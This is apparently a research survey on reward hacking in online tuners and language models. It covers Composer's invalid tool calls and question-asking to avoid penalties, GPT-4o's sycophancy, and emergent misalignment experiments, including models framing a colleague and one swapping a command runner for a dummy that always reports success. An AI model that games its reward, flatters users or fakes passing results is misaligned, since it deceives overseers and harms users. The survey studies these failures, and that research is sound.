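Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The score depended on 20 readings taken over two milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough over that time to score well. An oscilloscope later showed a weak output whose frequency fluctuated rapidly.

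The experimenters gave no credit for frequencies below 60 cycles a second, because British mains electricity alternates at 50 and can leak into a circuit as hum. This rule didn't guard against radio signals, which they hadn't anticipated.

In one respect, a real system offers more loopholes than a simulator. A simulator contains only the influences its programmers put in, so a simulated circuit could not have evolved to use radio waves. Real hardware can be affected by anything nearby. Some of the circuits Layzell evolved worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Others stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

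This search resembles online tuning because a program with no knowledge of electronics changed settings on a real device and kept whatever scored well. But it could also rewire the circuit, which gave it far more freedom than most tuners have. A tuner with 12 temperature and flow settings cannot build an aerial, but it can still benefit from anything that affects its readings, including things nobody thought to list.

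### A coding model that learns from its users

The best-documented live case involves a language model. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer partly on the reactions of people who are using it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle:

1. The company collects billions of tokens (words or word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version.
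2. It converts users' responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model's weights.
4. It tests the new version for serious regressions and, if there are none, releases it.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so almost all the training data come from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues expect older data to increase the risk of overoptimization, which fits the earlier finding that fresh measurements help.

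They also ran A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users, on a model called Composer 1.5. The measure of edits that stay in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error. Jackson and colleagues also don't say whether the edit measure is a share of all edits. If it is, the model could also have raised it by avoiding difficult edits.

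The training produced two reward hacks. One involved tool calls, the structured instructions Composer issues to read files or run commands. The company originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so those examples could never bring a negative reward. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The company fixed this by keeping the examples and counting them as failures.

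The other hack involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so that part could not penalize it for code it didn't write. Composer began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never favored a risky edit over another question. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the company had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

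Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate but give no evidence of intent. Ordinary reinforcement is enough to explain both hacks.

### The same loopholes with a knob

Some of Composer's behavior depended on language, because it had to judge from a written request whether it was likely to fail and had to write a plausible question. But the loopholes were in the rules for counting results, and a numeric tuner could exploit similar rules.

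The broken calls worked because the model's action affected whether its result counted. Suppose a web service's tuner discards any hour with missing latency data. Under a cautious setting, latency is 100 milliseconds in every hour. Under an aggressive setting, it is 80 milliseconds in eight hours out of ten. In the other two, the server is so overloaded that latency reaches 400 milliseconds and the logging program fails. The true average is

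0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 400 = 144 milliseconds,

but the tuner sees only the eight good hours and records 80. It will choose the aggressive setting. It doesn't need to predict which hours will go badly, because the overload itself removes the evidence. Cursor's correction would work here too: the operator could count a missing hour as a bad one.

The clarifying questions worked because tasks the model declined did not count against it. A scheduler can also decline tasks. Suppose it receives 80 short tasks, 99% of which finish on time, and 20 long tasks, half of which finish on time.

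| Policy | On time, as a share of tasks started | On time, as a share of tasks submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Start every task | 89% | 89% |
| Start only the short tasks | 99% | 79% |

If the tuner's reward is the share of started tasks that finish on time, it will learn to leave long tasks waiting. The grant ratio in the SelfTune study divides by all submitted tasks, so that tuner could not have gained by starting fewer of them. Both examples are inferences from how the rewards work, and no published study has reported either behavior in a deployed numeric tuner.

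### Do real users make hacks harder to get away with?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users want their work done and notice when it isn't. Each attempted hack is then a bug report that the company can use to improve the reward.

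This argument has some merit because live use produces evidence that a benchmark lacks, such as whether people keep an edit or delete it. But the argument depends on a reward that "truly captures what users want," and a reward that did so completely would leave nothing to hack. Composer's reward did not do this completely, and higher rewards led to broken tool calls.

Users' reactions did not correct the model automatically either. The company caught the drop in editing because it was tracking the editing rate, which was not part of the reward. The same kind of monitoring works in simulated training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later model that did its main reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. During that training, the team saw the model begin to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal, and they occasionally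 added rewards to correct such habits. So a live system provides more evidence of hacking, but someone still has to choose what to measure and look at the results.

### When a worse service scores better

Users can also react to a bad change in ways that improve the metric. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more advertisements because the ordinary results were less useful.

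The bug was not reward hacking, because no optimizer caused it. But Bing's management used both numbers to judge progress. A tuner that was rewarded for revenue per user and controlled a setting that affected the quality of results could have moved toward the same outcome, with real users supplying the misleading data.

Kohavi and colleagues explain the problem by splitting the monthly number of queries into three factors:

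queries = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session).

An experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so total queries depend on sessions per user and queries per session. Satisfied people return more often, so more sessions per user is a good sign. More queries per session is usually a bad sign, because people are taking longer to find an answer. If poor results raised queries per session by 15% and cut sessions per user by 4%, total queries would still rise by about 10%. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its evaluation.

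Lost log data can also make a worse service score higher. Many websites record a click by sending a small request, called a beacon, as the user leaves the page. Some browsers cancel beacons when the next page starts to load, and Safari sometimes lost more than half of them. In one experiment, extra code slightly delayed users after each click. Recorded clicks went up because the delay gave more beacons time to reach the server, not because people clicked more.

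The length of that delay can be a setting. Until March 2010, several Microsoft sites waited up to two seconds for the beacon, which slowed each click by about 400 milliseconds on average. Suppose a tuner controls the wait and its reward is the number of recorded clicks. With no wait, users make 1,000 clicks and the site loses 20% of the beacons, so it records 800. With a wait, annoyed users make only 970 clicks, but the site loses 5% of the beacons and records about 920. The tuner measures a 15% gain while true clicks fall by 3%. In this hypothetical case, the tuner manipulates the execution environment by changing one number.

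Kohavi and colleagues found this fault by comparing browsers, which they could do because logging was more reliable for Internet Explorer users. That browser finished sending its beacons even after the user had left, so an increase that appeared only in other browsers was probably false.

### Approval as a reward

Live tests with users can miss a problem that a full release soon reveals, as happened with OpenAI's chatbot model GPT-4o. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company released an update on April 25 that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

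The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This part of the mechanism depends only on how rewards are combined, so it can also occur in systems that don't use language. Suppose the older signal gives a flattering answer −2 and the new one gives it +3. Averaged with equal weights, the score is +0.5, so training now favors an answer it previously discouraged. In the same way, an operator who adds a popular new metric to a tuner's reward can reverse which settings the tuner favors.

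Before the update's release, offline evaluations found nothing wrong and some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but real users in A/B tests rated it well. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) reports that OpenAI went ahead because of those ratings. These users were also the people at risk of harm, and many of them liked the answers at the time. In an earlier statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

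After the release, users complained publicly and the company acted within three days. This supports Jackson and colleagues' view that people expose hacks. But flattery is easy to recognize, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Few people would complain about a slightly out-of-date web page or a slightly warm office, and even fewer could trace the problem to a tuner.

### What the cooling tuner could measure

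The cooling study by Luo and colleagues gives the most detailed account of how a learned tuner measures a physical plant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts it as a case of reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, but excludes Google's better-known data-center cooling for lack of a public primary source confirming the method. Luo and colleagues report many measurement difficulties, but reward hacking isn't among them.

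Some sensors stuck at one value, jumped suddenly or gave physically impossible readings. Others used different units from the limits engineers had written for them. Temperature sensors drifted over months and then jumped when someone recalibrated them. The team repaired some of the faulty data and dropped the rest from training. Automatic checks caught many of the faults during live control, but people found others only by watching the tuner closely or after the plant had switched back to its old controller.

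These faults could create loopholes. If a sensor reads half a degree too cold, the water can be half a degree too warm while every limit appears satisfied, and the energy saving will be real. The old controller used the same sensors, so the daily comparison with it would partly cancel this error. But a learning program could also come to favor the chiller whose sensor most understated the water temperature, which a fixed rule would not. In the live tests, the team did not let the tuner choose the order in which the chillers ran, because the effects of that choice lasted for weeks. This restriction would also have limited the loophole.

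The reward may also omit effects on other equipment. It counted the energy used by the chiller plant, which supplies cold water, but not by the fans that blow air through the buildings. Warmer water saves energy in the chillers but can make the fans work harder. Limits on the plant's readings protected comfort, and there is no sign that energy use shifted to the fans, but no one could have detected such a shift from the reward alone.

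The comparison could also have missed energy use that the tuner delayed. The team excluded the two hours after each daily handover from its analysis so that one controller's effects would not count toward the other's results. If the tuner had put off some cooling until just after its day ended, the extra energy used in those two hours would have counted against neither controller. Any extra energy used after that would have counted against the old controller. The exclusion was a sensible way to make the comparison fair, but it removed the hours in which a short delay would have been easiest to see.

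### How a tuner changes the data it learns from

The cooling team had about ten times as much data from the old controller as from the tuner, but the old data were less useful. The old controller followed fixed rules, so many settings had hardly varied. Networks trained on its data predicted energy use well from the weather and the building's demand, without using the settings. Ordinary measures of prediction error didn't reveal this. Engineers found it by changing one setting at a time in the model and checking whether the predicted effect made physical sense. They eventually trained the networks only on the tuner's data.

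A tuner's choices therefore determine what it can learn later. If it settled on one configuration and stopped exploring, it would produce the same kind of uninformative data as the old controller. Its choices can also change the system itself. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls this *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning that an algorithm's own behavior changes the distribution of its inputs. For example, a recommendation system can predict clicks more accurately by learning users' tastes, or by driving away the users whose tastes are hard to predict.

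*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) makes a similar distinction between *learning* and *steering*. A latency tuner would be steering if it made the service so slow for demanding customers that they left and the remaining traffic was easier to serve quickly.

An engineer might hope to prevent steering by rewarding only immediate results, since changing the user base pays off later. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a simple simulation. In each round, a learner either *defects* or *cooperates*, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice:

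| | Previous choice: defect | Previous choice: cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Defect now | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cooperate now | −1 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but cooperating adds 1 to the next reward. A learner that maximizes only its current reward should defect.

Simple learners did not cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained many copies at once, replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth, and varied their learning rates. Many learners then cooperated, although the reward in each round had not changed, because the outer loop selected copies that were benefiting from their own earlier choices. A company that regularly copied settings from its best-scoring machines to all the others would be running a similar loop.

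Even without an outer loop, a standard method called Q-learning cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. It estimates the value of each choice by averaging past rewards, and it usually repeats its last choice. Most of its data on cooperating therefore came from rounds that followed cooperation, where the reward was 0, and most of its data on defecting came from rounds that followed defection, where the reward was −0.5. The estimates mixed the effect of the current choice with the effect of the previous one. A tuner that changes its settings slowly could make the same error.

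Cooperation does no harm in this game, but the result shows that a short reward window doesn't reliably stop a learner from shaping its future inputs. Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which users could change their interests or leave. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and made users leave sooner. They designed the environment to allow these shifts, so the experiment does not show how common they are in practice. Moving learners between copies of the environment prevented most of the cooperation in the simple tests but did not work well in the recommender.

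### Settling on a bad setting

Research on *performative prediction*, a term from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), examines where such a process ends up. The data that a system produces depends on the setting of the program running on it. A setting is *performatively stable* if it is the best choice for the data produced under it, so retraining on that data gives no reason to change it. The *performative optimum* is the setting that gives the best results after the system has fully reacted, and it may be a different setting.

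*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of online learning algorithms converges to stability. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable points converge to the worst possible one.

A hypothetical capacity tuner can show the same pattern. It sets the capacity x of a service between 0 and 1. Demand is s, the benefit is x·s, and running costs are x²/2. Users respond to the quality of the service, so demand gradually adjusts to 0.75x. If the tuner treats current demand as fixed, its best choice is x = s. Starting from full capacity, the sequence is:

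| Event | Capacity | Demand | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Tuner cuts capacity | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Some users leave | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Tuner cuts capacity again | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| More users leave | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Each cut improves the next reading, and each improvement is real at the time, but the service still shrinks toward zero, where the net benefit is also zero. If the tuner used the same reward formula but waited for demand to adjust before each reading, it would measure 0.75x² − x²/2, or 0.25x², which is highest at full capacity.

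### How feedback delay keeps a hack alive

A harmful setting can survive if its benefits show up in the metric before its costs do. Linden (2012) recalls that pop-up advertisements won A/B tests at Amazon because they raised revenue in the short term. Amazon kept them for months, until it could show that they were hurting customers' long-term happiness and its own revenue.

Kohavi and colleagues measured how long such effects last at Bing. After one 47-day experiment, its participants continued to behave differently for about three weeks. Another group, which had a very bad experience because of a bug, had not fully recovered three months later. A tuner that tried new settings on the same people would have attributed these lingering effects to the new settings.

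Longer tests do not always make the damage clearer. For sessions per user, Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error barely shrank over a month, because differences between users grew along with the amount of data. They could reduce the margin only by including more users each day, which a tuner on a single machine cannot do.

The number of updates made before a harm appears also matters. If the harm took 30 days to appear, Cursor's five-hour cycle could produce 144 new versions of the model in that time. SelfTune, with its about 20 daily rounds, could settle on a harmful value before anyone saw the harm.

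Its algorithm, Bluefin, might not move the knob back even then. Harm from a setting used a month ago lowers today's reward by the same amount whichever random direction Bluefin tries, so on average it cancels out of the update. The metric could fall for months without Bluefin reversing the change. This follows from the update rule, but nobody has tested it on a live system. A Bayesian optimizer might do better if it kept similar settings for weeks, because its surrogate would then associate some of the delayed harm with the settings that caused it.

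With longer rounds, the reward would reflect delayed harm, but tuning would take longer. Cursor faces a similar trade-off with Composer, whose users now respond within about an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. For SelfTune, a 30-day round would capture the harm in this example, but 20 rounds would take about 20 months, and the workload could change several times before the tuner settled.

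## Can a tuner that games its metric become misaligned in other ways?

A numeric tuner that games its metric probably won't become misaligned in other ways, because it has almost no other behavior to change and no concept of cheating. No published experiment seems to have tested this on a tuner, so the answer depends on why emergent misalignment happens in language models. It does happen in them, but less consistently than the best-known results suggest.

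### Training on examples of bad behavior

Researchers first found emergent misalignment through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. The resulting model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about topics unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. This suggests that the model learned from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code itself.

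Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on short conversations in which an assistant games a stated measure of success, often in tasks that involve no computing. The models then hacked new tasks, including more realistic ones, and some also became misaligned in other ways.

Training on examples of hacked code can have a narrower effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects, and it became broadly misaligned. When they instead fine-tuned it on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on their tests, it scored 0% on the same misalignment test. But it more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that blocked its task. A version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on about 80% of its coding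 tasks showed a similar pattern.

### Cheating learned from reward

Tuners learn from rewards, so the closer comparison is with language models that discover how to cheat during reinforcement learning. In November 2025, Anthropic reported emergent misalignment in models that learned to reward hack in its production coding environments, meaning that they also misbehaved in tests unrelated to those coding tasks.

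Anthropic's models and training environments are not public, so a team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment in March 2026 with the open models Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion). Their coding tasks had three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit with a success signal before the tests ran, or add a configuration file that changed the reported results.

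In the *prompted* setting, the instructions described these exploits and told the model not to use them. In the *document-trained* setting, the model first trained on roughly 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and blog posts about the exploits, and the instructions during reinforcement learning did not mention the exploits. The team also trained no-hack baselines, which went through the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed.

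All four models learned to hack in the prompted setting under most KL penalty strengths. In the document-trained setting, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The team then gave the models six tests of misaligned behavior. In one, the model is a trading assistant and learns that the firm will expand its AI program if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. The model can fabricate a violation to frame a colleague. The table shows the most misaligned prompted run for three of the models and both document-trained runs for each Olmo model.

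| Setting | Model | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Olmo 7B | 4.3% | 18% |
| Prompted | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% |
| Prompted | GPT-OSS-20B | 4.1% | 4% |
| Document-trained | Olmo 7B | 12.8% and 10.0% | 65% and 39% |
| Document-trained | Olmo 32B | 6.3% and 5.7% | 25% and 15% |

GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, showed little rise over its no-hack baseline in the prompted setting. The 12.8% comes mostly from one test, and the other five averaged only about 2.4%. The no-hack baseline for that model had also become slightly more misaligned, which makes it less certain that hacking caused the rise. The evidence for Olmo 32B is stronger because its score rose significantly above its baseline. But the documents had already made both models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning.

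The team also combined the two settings by mistake. A run of Olmo 7B then showed the highest average misalignment, 14.8%, while GPT-OSS-120B became significantly less misaligned.

Another 2026 study found reward hacking with almost no wider misalignment. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B and a second open model, Kimi K2.5, by reinforcement learning alone on a more varied set of coding tasks, without telling the models about any exploits. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in one environment it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both models also hacked more in unfamiliar environments. Their misalignment scores on the same six tests stayed near zero, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test it had also failed before training.

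Both models became broadly misaligned after supervised training on bad examples, so neither was immune. The researchers' best guess is that reinforcement learning taught the models a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition. They caution that nearly all their tasks involved software, and that longer or better-tuned training might have produced a different result.

The newest replication did find wider misalignment. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Misalignment rose as the model learned to hack, but not in runs where it never learned to. This is good evidence that hacking can cause wider misalignment, though it comes from one model and one environment.

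Nobody has yet explained why these studies disagree, but they show that learning to cheat for reward is not enough to produce emergent misalignment, even in a large language model.

### The character explanation

The leading explanation starts with pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text by and about many kinds of people, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad answers then makes such answers more likely, which it can do by strengthening the model's representation of a character who would give them. That character also lies, threatens people and admires tyrants, so the model starts to do those things too.

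Wang and colleagues looked for such characters with a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to a recognizable kind of text. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad answers, and then the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the activity of the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed their misalignment. The feature was also more active in the version trained to cheat on tests, despite its score of 0%.

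*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found features with similar effects in four open models. In one model, adding a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. When the team searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

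However, fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, while fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A link to villains in the text is therefore not enough to reliably cause misalignment, and the form of the training examples also matters.

The structure also seems to exist before fine-tuning. Nadaf gave an open model with 14 billion parameters the same answers twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful. The differences in the model's internal activity defined a small set of directions, which were similar across four unrelated subject areas. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning on bad examples cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. But the block also stopped the model from learning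 the narrow bad behavior, so the experiment does not show that one can prevent the broader misalignment while keeping the narrow behavior.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says the reasons for such broad generalization are contested, and notes that measured rates shift substantially when different judges score the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was sensitive to minor properties of the training data. Its misaligned models at first seemed to recover after a few good examples, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.

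A competing explanation, which Nadaf calls *accumulation*, doesn't depend on the model having a character. Training changes whichever parameters help with the narrow task, and some of those parameters also affect other behavior. His results mostly favor the character explanation, but accumulation matters here because it could apply to any network with shared parameters, including a tuner's.

### What a tuner would need

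The character explanation applies only if a system has other behaviors that depend on the same parameters, a learned concept of cheating, and a link between that concept and other bad conduct.

Jose and Stastny found that learning to hack can change a model's behavior in an unrelated area when training text has linked the two. Learning to hack did not normally change how often Llama 3.3 gave consequentialist answers to ethical questions, meaning answers that judge actions by their results. They then trained the model on about 19,000 synthetic documents that described reward hackers as consequentialists. The documents alone had little effect, but the model gave many more consequentialist answers once it also learned to hack.

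Removing an existing link was harder. When the documents instead presented hacking as acceptable, the model expressed that view but became even more misaligned after it learned to hack.

#### A Bayesian optimizer

A Bayesian optimizer's surrogate consists of its past readings and a few fitted numbers, and its only behavior is to propose settings. A misleading reading can spread only to its predictions for other settings. In a common type of surrogate, the correlation between the results of two timeouts that are d milliseconds apart is

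exp(−d² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ is a distance fitted to the data. In the example web service, a timeout of 100 milliseconds cut the average latency of all replies by 40 milliseconds by turning slow pages into errors. Suppose ℓ is 50 milliseconds, and the surrogate otherwise expects no gain. After that one reading, and ignoring noise, it predicts a gain of about 24 milliseconds for a timeout of 150, about 5 for a timeout of 200, and almost nothing for a timeout of 300.

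The reading could also change ℓ, which would change the predictions for every timeout. So some of the tuner's behaviors share parameters, but they are all choices of timeout.

The optimizer has no concept of cheating that could link gaming its metric to other misconduct. If a larger cache really made requests faster and cut average latency to 55 milliseconds, the surrogate would record the same number as it does when a short timeout games the metric. Betley and colleagues' security-course experiment changed the apparent purpose of the code, but a latency reading contains no information about purpose.

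#### A small neural policy

A neural policy has more shared parameters, because the same weights produce its settings in every situation. Consider a very simple policy that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get a water temperature. Its inputs are a constant 1 and the outdoor temperature on a scale from −1 to 1. On a hot afternoon the inputs are (1, 0.8), and on a cold night they are (1, −0.8). If training changes each weight in proportion to its input, the change in the night setting for each degree of change in the afternoon setting is

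(1 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.22 degrees.

As a small example of accumulation, suppose the policy learns to run the water too warm in the afternoon because a faulty sensor hides the effect. It will also run the water slightly too warm at night, even if the sensor works properly then.

But the direction of the spread depends on the inputs and is unrelated to harm. Without the constant input, the night setting would fall by one degree. A larger network would mix its inputs in more complicated ways, but it couldn't deceive an operator in conversation, because its outputs would still be the same few temperatures and flows.

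A neural policy that reads sensors could learn to recognize a situation in which an exploit works, as in the earlier example of the 3 a.m. check. But its readings don't indicate that people object to failed pages at other hours, or that avoiding a check resembles lying. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) draws a similar contrast with older reinforcement learning, noting that large models can reason about how they are evaluated.

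| What the spread needs | Language model | Bayesian optimizer | Small neural policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other behaviors with the same parameters | Yes, almost everything it writes | Only predictions for other settings | Only its settings in other situations |
| A concept of cheating | Yes, from text | No | No, at most a signal that an exploit will work |
| A link from cheating to other bad conduct | Yes, though its strength may vary | No | No |

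The entries for the two tuners are inferences from how such programs work. Size alone does not determine whether a system that games its metric becomes misaligned in other ways. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues that found emergent misalignment in language models with as few as 500 million parameters, about 70,000 times as many as in the small controller that supervised program repairs. A numeric controller with 500 million parameters would still lack the text from which a language model learns about cheating.

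### Small policies can also generalize badly

Small networks trained without any text can pursue the wrong goal in a new situation, which may look like evidence against this argument. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this in simple video games. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent still acts competently after conditions change but seems to pursue a different goal from the one its reward described. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

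The team trained neural networks that saw only the game's pixels, and then changed one feature of each game:

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin can be anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end and usually ignored the coin |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
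| Maze with shapes | The reward is for reaching a yellow line | The maze has a red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them |

In CoinRun, running right and reaching the coin earned the same reward during training, so the agent could not learn from the reward which one mattered. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent pursue it much more reliably. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) later reduced the problem in grid worlds with training methods that focus on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result.

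A tuner could make the same mistake. If a neural autoscaler reads the clock and the number of requests, and traffic always rises at 9 a.m. during its training, it may learn to add servers at 9 a.m. instead of when requests increase. It would then add unneeded servers on a public holiday and have too few if a news story brought a rush of visitors at midnight.

This is a failure at the autoscaler's own task. The midnight rush reveals that it had not distinguished between two readings that had always moved together, but it still only adds and removes servers. Similarly, the CoinRun agent that missed the coin still ran and jumped through the level as it had during training. Emergent misalignment connects different kinds of behavior, such as writing insecure code and praising dictators. These have little in common except the kind of person who might do both, and a network needs to have learned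 about people to connect them.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward hacking in that the agent gets a low reward rather than a high one, as Langosco and colleagues point out. The autoscaler's reward would fall during the midnight rush, so an operator could notice the problem from the ordinary metric. An online tuner would also learn from the new data, although it might see too few midnight rushes to learn much. A tuner like Bluefin can't make this particular mistake because it reads neither the clock nor the traffic.

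### One fault in many services

A single fault could spread across a fleet of tuners. Companies often run the same tuner in many places, as Microsoft did with SelfTune. If all the tuners receive the same faulty metric, each can find the same harmful setting without learning from the others. Improving the search algorithm would not remove the fault.

Copying settings or policies between services can make the problem much worse. Suppose 1,000 services use a latency metric that rewards very short timeouts, and each tuner has a 0.1% chance of finding the harmful timeout in a given month. If the tuners work separately, on average one service is affected. The chance that at least one tuner finds the harmful timeout is

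1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Now suppose the company copies the best-scoring configuration to every service at the end of the month, and the harmful timeout scores best wherever it appears. There is then a 63% chance that all 1,000 services will have it, and the expected number affected rises from 1 to about 632. The company is now selecting for the exploit across the whole fleet, much as the outer loop does in Krueger and colleagues' simulation, even though the tuners are no more likely to find it than before.

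These hypothetical figures assume that the same setting scores well everywhere, but real services differ. In the SelfTune study, the tuned intervals differed so much between clusters that an operator would have had good reason not to copy them. A shared neural policy could spread more easily, because it can adapt its settings to each service and still follow the same faulty rule, such as shortening the timeout whenever traffic rises. A new tuner that starts from another service's past readings can also be skewed by errors in them, at least until it has collected enough readings of its own.

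Copied faults are easier to trace than emergent misalignment, because an engineer who finds a harmful timeout in one service knows what to look for in the others. But they can be harder to notice. While only one service has the harmful timeout, its failed requests stand out against those of the other 999 services. Once every service has it, the error rate is the same across the fleet, and engineers would have to compare it with older records or check the pages independently to find the problem.

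## What changes when the tuner is a language model?

A language model has learned from text what settings and metrics are for, so it can avoid some harmful settings that a numeric tuner would have to try. It can also find more ways to game a metric, especially if it can write code or run commands. The reward-hacking results from training apply most directly when the tuning reward changes the model's weights. If the weights stay fixed, feedback in the prompt can still lead the model to optimize for the metric.

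### How the new tuners work

*TuxBot* (Liargkovas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) describes a tuner for the Linux settings that control processor scheduling, power, memory and networking. In each round, the program takes measurements for five seconds, then gives a language model the goal, a description of each setting, the current readings and the results of recent changes. The goal might be to minimize P99 latency, the time within which 99% of requests finish.

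A small, fast model proposes new values in each round, and a slower one revises the strategy every few tens of seconds. Neither model can write to the operating system. A separate validator accepts only knobs on an approved list, checks each value and makes the change. The tuner also keeps records of past sessions. When a new session begins, it retrieves the three most similar records, and the slower model condenses them into advice.

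*An Expert in Residence* (2025), by some of the same researchers, describes a simpler tuner in which one model adjusts one or two settings of the Linux scheduler. DAPLab, the Columbia University laboratory behind the project, describes safeguards that let operators approve or reverse changes.

*Towards Agentic OS* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that can also write code. The system, sched-agent, divides the work among four language-model agents. The first examines the workload and writes down a goal, the second chooses a strategy, the third builds and deploys a scheduler, and the fourth reviews the results. Before deployment, a verifier checks the code for memory errors, endless loops, and tasks that never get to run. It then tests the scheduler in a small virtual machine. After a limited release, the system switches back if performance drops.

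*TuneAgent* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained models by reinforcement learning to choose among the Linux kernel's more than 18,000 build options. This is offline tuning, because the options take effect only after someone compiles the kernel and restarts the machine. The reward combines a point for the correct answer format, a point for a valid option value, and an estimate of the change in performance. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, makes that estimate because benchmarking every candidate kernel would take too long.

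| System | What the model chooses | Does the reward change its weights? | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuxBot | 8 Linux knobs in the main tests, up to 41 in others | No | 72.5% average improvement over default settings |
| *An Expert in Residence* | One or two scheduler settings | No | 5% to 7.1% over Bayesian optimization, 2.98% over a human expert |
| sched-agent | Scheduler settings or code | No | Compiled a kernel 1.79 times as fast; cut average latency on batch jobs by 20% |
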